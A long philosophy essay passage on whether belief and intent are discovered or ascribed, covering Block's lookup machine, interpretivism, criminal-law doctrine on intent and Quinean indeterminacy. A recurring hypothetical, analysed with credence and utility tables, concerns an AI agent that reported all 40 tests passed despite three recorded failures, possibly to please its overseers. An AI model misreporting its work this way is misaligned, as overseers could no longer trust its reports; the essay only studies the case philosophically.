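The claim that beliefs cause behaviour leaves open whether something could behave exactly like a believer without being one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine meant to show that something could. He is arguing against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

Block imagines a machine that a person questions by keyboard for an hour. Only finitely many series of sentences can be typed in that time, and a huge team of programmers has listed every one that reads as a conversation in which at least one side makes sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the questioner's next sentence,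 it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

The list would be enormous. Block supposes, admitting that the number is arbitrary, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful English sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. The number of possible strings is then

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100}=10^{1500}$$

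and each further sentence multiplies it by another 10<sup>15</sup>. The programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the questioner might say at each point. They would need 10<sup>15</sup> replies to her first remark, 10<sup>30</sup> to her second and 10<sup>15*n*</sup> to her *n*th. By her sixth remark, about seven minutes into the conversation, that makes 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

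Block thinks the string-searching machine has no intelligence at all, because it does almost nothing with its input. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a toaster, as Williams's remark quoted earlier echoes, and to a man who seems to hold his own against two chess grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves onto the other's board. He allows that a thinker could owe its abilities to a designer, since people could build a machine that learned and solved problems for itself. He adds that the string-searching machine would be no more intelligent if it had come together by accident.

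He also does not require thinkers to work as we do, and would count Martians as intelligent even if they processed information very differently from humans. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies involves no thought. If he is right, and a thing without thought has no beliefs, then no amount of sensible conversation guarantees that a machine has beliefs, even if it would have replied just as sensibly to other questions.

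This is a serious problem for Dennett, because we could predict the machine's replies very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha. Davidson can avoid the problem because the machine, like his swamp replica, never learned its words from the things they stand for.

### A body run from Mars

Block's machine only talks, but he argues that programmers could in principle build a robot that behaved like a person in every situation by listing responses to every possible pattern of sensory stimulation in the same way. In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body without a brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer holds a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. The body therefore walks, talks and flinches exactly as a human would. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs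 or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

Byrne finds this verdict debatable and considers the parts of the story separately. If it mattered that the puppeteers had plans of their own, an interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians had minds before she could interpret The Body. But the Martians might be marionettes run from Venus, and the Venusians might be marionettes run from Pluto, so she might never get to The Body. Byrne thinks that neither the Martians' plans nor their distance matters. If someone shrank the computer and put it inside The Body's skull, that should not change our considered opinion of The Body's mental life. This seems right, so the case depends on the computer's list. Without Mars, The Body is much like the robot version of Block's machine.

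### What an interpretivist can say

An interpretivist can insist that the machine and The Body do have beliefs. Our reluctance to agree may come from imagining something like a large filing cabinet, when a table that could handle every possible conversation would be unlike anything we have encountered. Block warns, in discussing similar cases, that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone. He also considers what he would say if humans turned out to work by searching for strings, and although he isn't sure, he allows that he might then have to call the machine intelligent. We would hardly conclude, in that case, that nobody had ever believed anything. Still, Block can reply that we have excellent evidence that humans don't work that way, and anyone who credits the machine with beliefs has to accept that searching through pre-written lines is enough for belief.

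Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block answers that he needs only a logical possibility, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a good answer to anyone who, like the interpretivists Byrne criticises, claims to know a priori that interpretation and belief must always coincide. It is much less effective against someone who claims only that, in the actual world, whatever behaves like a believer is one. Block suggests that a simpler machine, with a limited vocabulary and a few conversational tricks, might do as well as a bored person who isn't really listening. But the number of conversations it must store still grows with every sentence. A real system that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever its questioner likes is almost certainly not looking up whole conversations, so its behaviour is also evidence about how it works internally.

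In reply to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett proposed that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly by some method that avoids this explosive growth. Block objects that this adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear. If a system only has to delay the explosive growth for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify, and if it has to avoid the growth altogether, humans may not.

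Byrne describes a more general way to bring in inner facts. If we would deny that someone had beliefs on discovering that he was a hollow shell controlled from Mars, we can let the ideal interpreter know that he is one. She would still start from behaviour and dispositions, but would withdraw her attributions if she learned that a table of stored responses had produced the behaviour. She would not need to find a representation for each belief, so an interpretivist can accept Byrne's suggestion without becoming a representationalist.

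However, anyone who takes this way out has to give up the claim that behaviour is enough for belief. Two systems could be disposed to do the same things in all circumstances, and yet only one of them might have beliefs. An interpreter who had never looked inside a system could be right about it, but her evidence would not guarantee that she was.

The interpreter would also need to know which inner facts count. Block mentions a robot that works out what you would do by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent either, even though it doesn't look anything up. If the interpreter adds an exception for each new device philosophers imagine, her theory will amount to a list of cases. To avoid that, she needs an account of what a believer's inner workings must be like, and representationalists already have one.

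The agent that reported 40 passed tests is not a table of stored conversations, and learning this would give the tribunal no reason to withdraw the attribution. But on this version of interpretivism, the tribunal would have to remain open to evidence that the agent's answers came from some other process that rules out belief, even if they were exactly what someone who knew about the failures would say.

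### Grounding belief in experience

Some philosophers would say that all of this misses what matters, because The Body might have no conscious experience. On their view, often called the phenomenal intentionality programme, experience is what makes mental states about anything. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* traces this view to Thomas Nagel's idea that there is something it is like for a subject to have an experience. When a tomato looks red and round to someone, the character of her experience already settles how things must be for the experience to be accurate. Supporters extend this to thought, saying there is also something it is like to think that the bridge is down. Experience fixes part of the thought's content from the inside, and causal links to the world can then settle which bridge it is about.

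Any believer would then have to be capable of conscious experience. It would not have to be conscious of all its beliefs at once, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that she has a sister. But her unconscious beliefs would need a suitable connection to experience, such as the conscious thoughts she would have if someone asked about her family. The unconscious inferences that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe are hard for this view to explain, because they seem to involve contents that affect a thinker's reasoning without her experiencing them. A supporter could say that those states get their content from conscious ones, but would have to explain how.

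This view is more demanding than representationalism. A system could have inner representations that caused its behaviour in all the ways Fodor described and still believe nothing, because it had no conscious experience. To find that the agent knew about the three failed tests, the tribunal would first have to find that the agent was capable of experience. The agent's answers and a complete account of its computations would not be enough to settle that without a theory of which systems are conscious.

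## Do courts discover intent and knowledge, or ascribe them?

Judges and juries assume, without requiring proof, that a human defendant is capable of experience and has a mind like theirs. But they have only his acts, his words and the circumstances from which to decide what he knew or meant to do. Some lawyers think courts use this evidence to discover what was already true of the defendant, while others think courts ascribe a state of mind to him as part of holding him responsible.

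Courts face this question constantly because most serious crimes have a mental element, which lawyers call mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). Someone who walks off with your umbrella hasn't stolen it if he thinks it is his. The outward part of a crime, called the actus reus, can depend on the mind too. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, gives the example of someone who puts sugar in his aunt's tea, which counts as attempted murder if he believes the sugar is poison and intends to kill her.

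### A fact like digestion

The best-known English statement of the discovery view comes from a civil case, *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors invited the public to lend it money, saying it would be used to improve the company's buildings and expand its trade, when they really wanted it to pay off pressing debts. A lender sued them for deceit, which requires a false statement of fact, so the court had to decide whether the directors had misstated a fact or merely announced a plan. Lord Justice Bowen held that they had misstated a fact, because the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he accepted that a man's state of mind is very difficult to prove.

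The ruling requires only that there was a fact about what the directors intended, which Davidson and Lewis would accept. The comparison also suggests that intention is something that goes on inside a person whether or not anyone looks.

According to Duff, many judges and textbook writers go further than Bowen needed to. They hold that an intention is a private state, which a jury can never see and must infer from what the accused did and said. On this view, the conduct is evidence of the intention but not part of it. Judges have remarked that no X-ray machine could reveal an intention. Abraham and Bung (2025) point out in *Zur Zukunft subjektiver Zurechnung*, a German collection on the mental element in crime, that the most promising source of information, the defendant's own account, is often missing as well. Nobody has to incriminate himself, and judges and prosecutors tend to be wary when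 defendants do say what they intended.

Lawmakers have sometimes told courts when to infer intent. The Bavarian Penal Code of 1813, quoted in *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory*, covered anyone who intentionally did something that, by general experience, leads directly and necessarily to an unlawful result. The court had to treat it as proved that he intended the result, unless clear evidence showed otherwise. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords went further and allowed a murder conviction to rest on what was foreseeable, whatever the accused had foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967. Stark (2013), in *It's Only Words*, finds it odd to speak of intention where a consequence was simply foreseeable. If intention is a fact about the defendant, the oddity is that such a rule can attribute to him an intention he never had.

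Kleinfeld, in *Why the Mind Matters in Criminal Law*, explains why the law should care about what was in an offender's mind. If Peter knocks Paul over by accident, we say that he tripped into Paul. If he wanted to hurt Paul, we say that he pushed him. Peter's body may move in almost the same way in both cases, but only the push is an assault. Kleinfeld thinks that crimes express contempt for values that a community depends on, and that punishment reaffirms those values. A court therefore has to know what was in the offender's mind to know what the act expressed. If Peter kills Paul by running into him while rushing to catch a plane, he has been careless and may have to pay damages, but his haste doesn't show the indifference to other people's lives that would make the killing a crime. He would show that indifference if he ran through the airport blindfolded for fun.

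Kleinfeld says that when we watch someone act, our impression of what he wants is a guess about what is in his head. On this view intent is something to discover, but Kleinfeld leaves open whether an act's meaning depends only on the actor's mind. If Jane holds a door open for John because she is compulsive, the gesture still has a social meaning that she does not control. A man who beats another may be thinking only of his pleasure in violence, yet the beating still conveys that his victim doesn't matter. These examples seem to show that acts can mean more to other people than the actor had in mind. They don't show that Jane intended to be considerate, and a court trying a crime of intent has to decide what the defendant intended.

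### Hart's verdicts and Geach's "if"

In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), H. L. A. Hart argued that people use sentences such as "he did it" mainly to hold someone responsible, much as they use "this is mine" to claim a right, and that philosophers had mistaken these sentences for descriptions. His model was a judge's decision that a contract is valid. The facts support the decision, but the judge does more than describe them.

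Hart added that such decisions are defeasible, meaning that certain further facts can defeat them. An offer and an acceptance normally make a contract, but not if one party lied to or threatened the other. Hart applied this to the mind as well, arguing that when a court says someone's consent was full and free, it is ruling out fraud, threats and the other things that would defeat consent, not reporting an ingredient found in all consenting minds. On this view, a court with only outward evidence doesn't have to infer a hidden event. It holds the defendant responsible if the basic case against him stands and he has no recognised defence.

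This describes many trials well, but courts still have to settle questions of fact. If the defence is that the defendant didn't know the gun was loaded, the court has to decide whether he knew.

Peter Geach raised a more general objection in "Ascriptivism" (1960). Someone who says "he hit her on purpose" may be holding a man responsible, but someone who says "if he hit her on purpose, he is guilty of assault" uses the same words without blaming anyone. Together, the two sentences entail that he is guilty of assault. That argument is valid only if "he hit her on purpose" means the same in both sentences. Its meaning therefore can't consist in the act of ascribing responsibility, since the second sentence ascribes none.

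Courts can't ignore this, because a judge's directions to a jury consist largely of "if" clauses. Jurors have to understand what it would be for the defendant to have intended to kill before they decide whether he had that intention.

Geach's objection requires only that "he intended to kill her" have a meaning that people can suppose to be true as well as assert. This does not show that intentions are inner states, because interpretivists can meet the requirement by saying that the sentence is true if the best interpretation of the man attributes that intention to him. Hart's theory only resembles interpretivism, since it concerns what people do when they say that someone acted intentionally, whereas interpretivism concerns what makes such a statement true.

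Hart left this essay out of *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), his collection of essays on criminal law, explaining that he no longer thought its main claims defensible. By then he could better explain why a mistaken verdict still takes effect, using his account of final and infallible decisions.

### The offender's head or the judge's

The German debate starts from a wider notion of intent, *Vorsatz*, which covers some people who neither aim at a result nor regard it as certain. In *Theorizing criminal intent*, de Jong (2011) explains that the minimum form of intent in most civil law systems is *dolus eventualis*. An offender has it if he was aware of a considerable possibility that his act would have a particular result, and approved of that result or reconciled himself to it. It can be hard to say what "reconciling himself" involved if he saw the risk and simply went ahead.

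*The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* compares two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the first, robbers strangled a man with a leather belt to stop him resisting. They realised he might die and found that extremely unwelcome, but the court held that they had killed him with intent. In the second, a man had unprotected sex although he knew there was a significant danger of passing on HIV and so causing death. The court held that he did not intend to kill, because people have to overcome a natural inhibition before they take a life and he had not done so. He was liable only for dangerous bodily harm. According to the article, the second decision fits an older theory on which intent requires inner approval of the result, but the first doesn't.

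The judges may have decided which defendants deserved to count as killers, then described the defendants' minds to match. The cases don't prove this, since the risk of death may have been quite different in each and people take remote risks less seriously. But it is hard to say what evidence could have shown that one man had overcome his inhibition and the other had not.

Abraham and Bung mention that the same problem has come up again with drivers who kill bystanders while racing through cities at night. Some lawyers say that such a driver must have willed the result in some sense, and others that a heightened form of knowledge is enough. In practice the gap may be small, because the first group must often infer will from outward circumstances. *Begriffskonzeptionen des dolus eventualis* (2006) criticises lawyers who require an element of will because they turn from what *dolus eventualis*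 is to how to prove it, and look for observable indicators to use in place of the will they have described. If a court convicts whenever it finds enough indicators, it is hard to see what difference the requirement of will still makes.

In a 1985 essay on the difficulty of proving intent, Joachim Hruschka claimed that courts ascribe intent rather than ascertain it. If he is right, they have trouble proving it because they are looking for the wrong kind of fact. On his view, a court can use outward evidence as its grounds for treating the act as the defendant's intentional doing, without having to infer an inner state from it. The idea has a background in Kant, who defined imputation, in a passage that de Jong quotes, as the judgement by which we regard someone as the author of an act. When the judgement also carries the legal consequences of the act, it is a judicial imputation.

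*Begriffe im Recht* criticizes the opposite assumption, that facts come ready-made and our concepts only describe them more or less well. It argues that lawyers make this assumption when they defend the view that intent requires will by saying that intent simply is will. The criticism is fair, because lawmakers could not learn from any study of offenders whether their word for intent should cover the robbers with the belt. But, as with boulders, choosing what a word covers does not create the things it covers.

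The title of Luís Greco's contribution to Abraham and Bung's collection asks whether intent is in the offender's head or the judge's. According to Abraham and Bung's summary, Greco opposes the claim that intent comes into being only when a court works through the events afterwards, and thinks it is false, confusing or both on every possible reading.

The answer depends largely on what "ascribe" means. A court that finds intent says something about the defendant, as does a witness who says that he had a beard. Its verdict also gives him the legal status of an intentional offender, even if the verdict is wrong. Both points hold if the court is ascertaining his intent, so neither shows that it is ascribing intent instead. But if the defendant had no intent until the court said so, a man who hit someone by accident could never complain that the court had got his intention wrong, and a murderer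 who was never caught would never have intended to kill anybody.

Hruschka is best read as claiming that the facts and the rules of imputation together settle whether someone acted intentionally, and that a court applies those rules. This view rightly implies that the murderer who escapes still acted intentionally. But it also allows a court to apply the rules wrongly, which makes ascribing intent look much more like ascertaining it. The view is a form of interpretivism if the rules are for working out what makes best sense of a person. If they are for deciding who deserves punishment, it only resembles interpretivism, because the rules could require a court to ascribe an intention that makes little sense of the person.

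Rules about blame are easiest to apply to actors with no human mind of their own, such as companies. Abraham and Bung argue that we can understand companies as knowing and wanting things, and suggest that the law may have to treat artificial actors similarly. But they offer this as a way to identify who is responsible for what in a complicated organisation, and it doesn't follow that a court could attribute whatever knowledge it liked to a company.

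### Seeing intention in action

Duff rejects an assumption behind the usual account of proof, that all we observe of other people is their bodily movements. He calls the view of mind that goes with it dualism. The term usually means the view that the mind is not physical, but he also uses it for the view that the mind is the brain and that, in practice, others can only infer its contents.

One of Duff's arguments concerns the inference from behaviour to mind. A doctor can infer measles from a rash because other people have observed the virus together with similar rashes. But if nobody can observe another person's intentions, each of us has seen intentions and behaviour go together only in our own case, which is a poor basis for conclusions about everyone else. Duff argues that looking at brains wouldn't help, because to learn which brain states are intentions, we would first need another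 way to tell when people have them.

Duff also denies that we start from mere movements when we attribute intentions. A witness in a pub who sees Ian punch Pat in the face will tell the court that she saw a punch, not that she saw a hand travel through the air and worked out the rest. If Ian buys a ticket to London, we can easily infer that he intends to go there. Duff thinks we could infer nothing about his intentions from a bare description of his arm and finger movements.

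His third argument is that nobody can identify an intention without reference to behaviour. The thought "I will do it" may express an intention or be idle, and nothing in the thought itself shows which. People sometimes fail to do what they intend, but Duff finds it inconceivable that everyone would always fail, because a state with no connection to action would not be intention.

Duff says he has only sketched these objections, not refuted dualism. The second objection is the most useful for understanding trials, since the evidence usually reaches a court already described as actions. The first has less force against Fodor and his successors, who believe in inner representations because these explain what people do, much as physicists believe in particles that nobody can see. Lewis could accept the third and still take intentions to be inner states, since he identified such states partly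 by their typical effects on behaviour.

Duff explains most clearly what a court does when he discusses Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set light to it. To discover why, he says, we have to look at her relations with Mrs Booth and a Mr Jones, her precautions against being caught and her failure to call the fire brigade. We also have to ask what she would have counted as success and what she would have done if she had found that Mrs Booth had moved away. All this shows that she wanted to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. Duff compares the court to someone reading a book with missing pages, who tries to work out its meaning from the rest. The reader may get it wrong, and so may the witness in the pub, if Ian was showing Pat a boxer's left hook and misjudged the distance. But they would correct the mistake by learning more about what was going on, without having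 to see into a hidden mental realm.

The intent behind an action can be harder to read than it looks. In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking a colleague to work, killing the driver. Duff says that if we know someone waited on a bridge and pushed a block off when he saw a car about to pass underneath, we can readily see what he was trying to do. The miners said they had wanted only to block the road or frighten their colleague, and they were ultimately convicted of manslaughter rather than murder because the judge had misdirected the jury on intent. Duff can reply that the jury needed more context, such as which lane the men had aimed at. But if there had been no more context to find, the same act would have had two readings, and Duff gives no rule for choosing between them.

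Of the legal views, Duff's is the clearest case of interpretivism, although he doesn't use the word. He holds that what someone intends could in principle be discerned in the larger pattern of her actions and responses, including what she would have done in other circumstances. The intention is nothing beyond this pattern and doesn't depend on anyone having discerned it, so this is a version of the best-fit claim. It is less ambitious than Lewis's version because it starts with actions that already involve intention, such as setting fire to petrol. That would be a weakness in a theory of how minds arise from physical facts, but courts don't need such a theory.

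De Jong also refuses to treat intent as something we could locate in the mind or in the act. He calls it mental "and therefore normative". A person's intention shows in what he does, and other people can interpret it because they share rules about what an action counts as. A raised hand counts as a bid in an auction room and as a request to speak in a classroom. De Jong says that the court reconstructs the intention that could be attributed to a reasonable person who acted as the defendant did in those circumstances. He is describing how courts should proceed, and he doesn't claim that his account matches the law of any country.

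If a tourist wanders into an auction and waves to a friend, he isn't bidding, though a reasonable person who raised his hand there would be. A court that asks only what a reasonable person would have meant will ascribe to the tourist an intention he didn't have. Its method will only resemble interpretivism, which is about the best interpretation of the actual person. The court would be interpreting him if it also considered that he had just seen his friend and knew nothing about auctions. De Jong would presumably prefer this, since he holds that an intention belongs to the person who has it as well as getting its meaning from others, and he wants to keep the legal concept of intent from moving too far from the ordinary one.

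### Choosing which facts to look at

Anyone who reads intention in a pattern has to decide how much to include in the pattern. Kelman, in *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law*, claims that criminal courts make such choices without defending or even noticing them, and that the choices often decide the case, because the judge has described the facts in a way that permits only one answer before he starts to reason from principles.

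Kelman's best example is a pair of American cases about whether a defendant acted voluntarily. In *Martin v State*, police arrested a drunken man at home and took him onto a public highway, where he used loud and profane language. An appeal court reversed his conviction for being drunk in public because the police had taken him there by force. In *People v Decina*, a man had an epileptic seizure while driving and killed several people. He was unconscious when the car hit them, but the court held him responsible because he had chosen to drive knowing he might have one.

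The court in *Decina* looked back to an earlier, voluntary decision. The court in *Martin* did not, though Kelman points out that it could have. Martin may have been beating his wife, which might well bring the police and end with him drunk in the street. Kelman thinks a man who behaves like that is almost certainly more likely to end up in public than an epileptic driver is to black out. He grants that the police may have come about an old warrant, which Martin could not have expected, but the court did not ask why they came.

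He finds a similar choice in descriptions of intent. A man who pulls a trigger certainly intends to pull it. It would be equally odd to say that he was thinking of the full legal definition of murder or that he was thinking only about his finger. What he intended seems to depend on how broadly the court describes it.

Kelman argues persuasively that courts leave these choices unexplained, but that doesn't mean nobody could explain them. A court could say openly why it looks further back at a driver than at a drunk. Kelman considers one such reason, that bad driving is more serious, but rejects it because the lighter penalty for public drunkenness already reflects the difference. His claim is about how courts argue and doesn't make him an interpretivist. It still raises a difficulty for interpretivists, because his judges don't realise they have chosen a standard, whereas the priest and the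 deacon who disagreed about the parishioner could at least have said what each of them meant by belief.

The tribunal considering the agent that reported 40 passed tests would face the same choice. If it looks at the whole task, including when the agent recorded three failures, it may be inclined to say that the agent knew of them. If it looks only at the report, the failures are entries in a log that the agent may not have been using. It could also treat losing track of the failures as a fault in itself, as the court did with Decina's decision to drive, but that would not be a finding that the agent knew of them when it reported.

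### From "infer" to "find"

In English law, the disagreement between discovery and ascription arises in murder cases. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and courts have struggled with defendants who foresaw such a result but did not want it. According to the commentary *Woollin*, the House of Lords held in *R v Moloney* (1985) that foresight was only evidence of intention. Yet Lord Bridge, who gave the main speech, also said that a result foreseen as morally certain was intended. In his example, a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester intends to go there, even if it is the last place he wants to be and he is only trying to escape from someone.

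In *R v Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal told judges how to direct juries in such cases. Jurors could not "infer" the necessary intention unless they were sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant had appreciated this. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface in a fit of anger. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if the man realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The Lords kept the *Nedrick* test but changed "infer" to "find".

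If jurors infer intention from foresight, then foresight is evidence of intention and not intention itself, so they could be sure that the defendant foresaw the death and still doubt that he intended it. Lord Steyn's explanation in *Woollin* suggests otherwise. Legum's *R. v. Woollin* quotes him as saying that the effect of the direction is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Foresight of this kind would then constitute intention in law, and jurors who were sure of it would not need to infer intention from it.

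But the direction only permits jurors to find intention. Stark notes that they do not have to, even where the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain. If jurors agree about everything the defendant foresaw, wanted and did, but are still free to decide either way, it is hard to see what fact they could be discovering. They seem to be ascribing intention instead. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the test as a rule of evidence, not a definition of intention, but admitted that there was very little difference between the two.

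On either reading, jurors must first be sure that the defendant appreciated what was virtually certain to happen, and they must work this out from outward evidence, as they did before *Woollin*. The choice of verb affects only the step from what he foresaw to what he intended. The freedom that "may find" gives a jury begins only after the jury has settled what the defendant knew, so a tribunal could not use it to decide whether the agent knew of the three failures.

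## When two interpretations fit equally well

Quine thought that anyone interpreting another person has something like the freedom that *R v Woollin* seems to give juries. If he was right, there may be no single best interpretation of a person. Anyone who holds that a person believes whatever the best interpretation attributes to her then has to say what she believes when two interpretations are equally good.

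### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine's linguist saw a rabbit run past, heard "Gavagai!" and wrote down "rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a second translator, who suspects that the speakers think of the world as made up of parts rather than whole things. He writes down "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still attached to its rabbit. Both translators test their guesses by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" They will always get the same results, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts.

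The translators could point to a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to favour translating "gavagai" as "rabbit", since the ear and foot are different parts of one rabbit. But to ask the question, they must already have translated the words for "is the same as", and the second translator can take those words to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so the answer fits his translation too. Gareth Evans and Fodor tried to improve on this kind of test, but Quine's defenders reply that a translator can always make another adjustment elsewhere.

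A tribunal might not care about this, since the two translators agree about when the whole sentence is true. Quine's second argument concerns whole sentences. Scientists can fit different theories to the same observations if they adjust their other assumptions. Two translators who agreed about every observation could therefore attribute different theories to the same speaker, and a sentence he accepts might be true on one translation and false on the other.

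Noam Chomsky objected that translators are no worse off than physicists, who also go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. Quine replied that translators have a further problem. Adopting a theory of nature commits us to a view of what the physical facts are, but two translators who accepted the same theory and knew every physical fact could still translate the speaker differently. Quine believed that if the physical facts don't settle something, there is no fact about it, so he concluded that neither translator was right or wrong.

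This is a claim about indeterminacy, which is different from ignorance. Nobody knows how many coins a Roman merchant was carrying when he drowned, but he was carrying some definite number, so an archaeologist might sensibly think it 70% likely that he had more than ten. Whether Hamlet had a mole on his shoulder is indeterminate, because Shakespeare neither gave him one nor ruled it out, and a critic who thought it 70% likely that he had one would have misunderstood the question. Nimtz (2005) describes the indeterminacy of reference as the thesis that every language has indefinitely many interpretations that are fundamentally different yet equally correct.

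Quine's conclusion depends on his view that only speakers' dispositions to verbal behaviour could bear on what they mean. A representationalist can reply that the translators are merely ignorant of the inner states that would decide between their translations. Critics including John Searle also point out that the argument applies to our own words, yet most of us are confident that we know we are talking about rabbits when we say "rabbit".

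### A false report in numbers

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson drew a parallel between interpreting speech and the theory of rational choice. Choices reflect credences and utilities together, just as speech reflects beliefs and meanings. With choices, it is easy to construct two different combinations of credences and utilities that fit equally well.

Suppose the agent that ran the 40 tests could report either "all passed" or "three failed", and would choose the report with the higher expected utility. Assignment A gives the agent a credence of 0.95 that three tests failed, and a utility of 1 for reporting "all passed" and 0 for reporting "three failed", whatever the truth. The expected utility of "all passed" is then 1, and that of "three failed" is 0.

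Assignment B gives the agent a credence of 0.05 that three tests failed, and a utility of 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. "All passed" has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and "three failed" has 0.05. Both assignments predict the agent's report, but that report was a lie only if A is correct. If B is correct, the agent had lost track of the failures and reported what it believed.

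Now suppose that before the agent reports, someone offers it a re-run of the tests that is certain to reveal the truth. On B, the re-run would raise the agent's expected utility by 0.05, from 0.95 to 1. On A, it would add nothing, because the agent would report success whatever the tests showed. If the re-run also causes a delay that lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, B predicts that the agent will accept the offer and A predicts that it will refuse.

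If the agent accepts, A is wrong, but the agent may still have lied. Assignment C restores the credence of 0.95 that three tests failed and changes what the agent wants. A true report now has a utility of 19 if all the tests passed and 1/19 if three failed. A false report still has a utility of 0. The expected utility of reporting "all passed" is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, and that of reporting "three failed" is 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.05, the same as on B.

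| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that three tests failed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of "all passed" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of "three failed" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected utility of a re-run, then the better report | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same method works for any choice. We can replace a credence *Cr(s)* with a different one, *Cr′(s)*, as long as neither is zero, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

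$$U'(a,s)=\frac{Cr(s)}{Cr'(s)}\,U(a,s)$$

Each product of credence and utility stays the same, so every expected utility does too. If we adjust all the utilities in this way, including the disutility of any delay, the two assignments will also predict the same choices after the agent learns more, provided the strength with which each new piece of evidence supports each possibility is the same under both. So no bet, and no price for a re-run, could distinguish B from C.

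A refusal would not have distinguished between the two interpretations either, because an honest agent in more of a hurry could also have refused. If it counted the delay as a loss of 0.1, it would have expected 0.9 from the re-run and 0.95 from reporting at once.

On assignment C, the agent thinks that three tests failed but says otherwise because it considers a false alarm 361 times as bad as a missed fault. The agent's choices can't rule out C, so we need a principle about what an agent can intelligibly want. Lewis's principles of humanity provide one, and they count against C because the basic values it assigns to the agent seem strange. But they would count against C less if the agent's training had penalised false alarms heavily and ignored missed faults.

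### Two scales for one temperature

Davidson was not troubled when two interpretations fit equally well. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. We can give the same air temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and no one infers from this that temperature isn't real.

The comparison fits one of his examples well. Suppose an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. If she makes similar changes everywhere, every other sentence also keeps its truth value, so she and a conventional interpreter will never disagree about whether a speaker has said something true.

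Some differences between assignments are also like this. Lewis treats the zero and the unit of desire as arbitrary. If we multiply B's utilities by 180 and add 32, the expected utilities of the two reports change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 203 and 41, but the agent believes and wants exactly what it did before.

It is harder to say this about B and C. A formula converts one into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so someone might call them two notations for the same dispositions. But then the question whether the agent believed that three tests had failed would have no answer until we picked a notation, just as we can't say whether it is above 20 degrees until we pick a scale. Curry reports that Davidson rejected this and held that there is a correct answer to whether someone has a given attitude. Davidson would therefore have to use charity to choose between B and C. An interpreter who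 had recorded three failures would believe that they happened, which favours C. But charity also favours B, because the desire to make true reports is easier to understand than C's peculiar weighting of mistakes.

Another of Davidson's examples fits the comparison with temperature scales badly. Someone who regularly calls emeralds "blue" may, like the friend who called a ketch a yawl, be using the word differently or have a false belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. Yet she has made a mistake under only one of them, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes whether it is freezing.

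### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls the temperature comparison flawed and offers a case in which the two interpretations really conflict. Brown and Jones broadly agree about what a woman called Ella believes and desires, but they differ on some details and so sometimes make different predictions. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Each treats his own errors as noise, and neither can find a pattern in them that would help him improve.

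Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that even if she does, Brown's interpretation may be no better than Jones's. Jones can dismiss his wrong prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, with "no deeper fact of the matter" about which one makes up her real beliefs.

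Dennett doesn't think that every interpretation is defensible. Someone might insist that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't believe the gun was loaded. They would then need another fantasy to explain why she made that mistake. Dennett would count this interpretation as refuted. Curry adds that genuine ties of the kind Dennett describes would be rare, if they happened at all.

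Suppose two engineers have each predicted a thousand of the agent's reports. One treats it as a system that wants to please its overseers, and the other as an accurate reporter that often loses track of things. Each is right 930 times, but they are wrong on different occasions. If neither engineer could do better, Dennett could say that there was no fact about whether the agent lied about the 40 tests.

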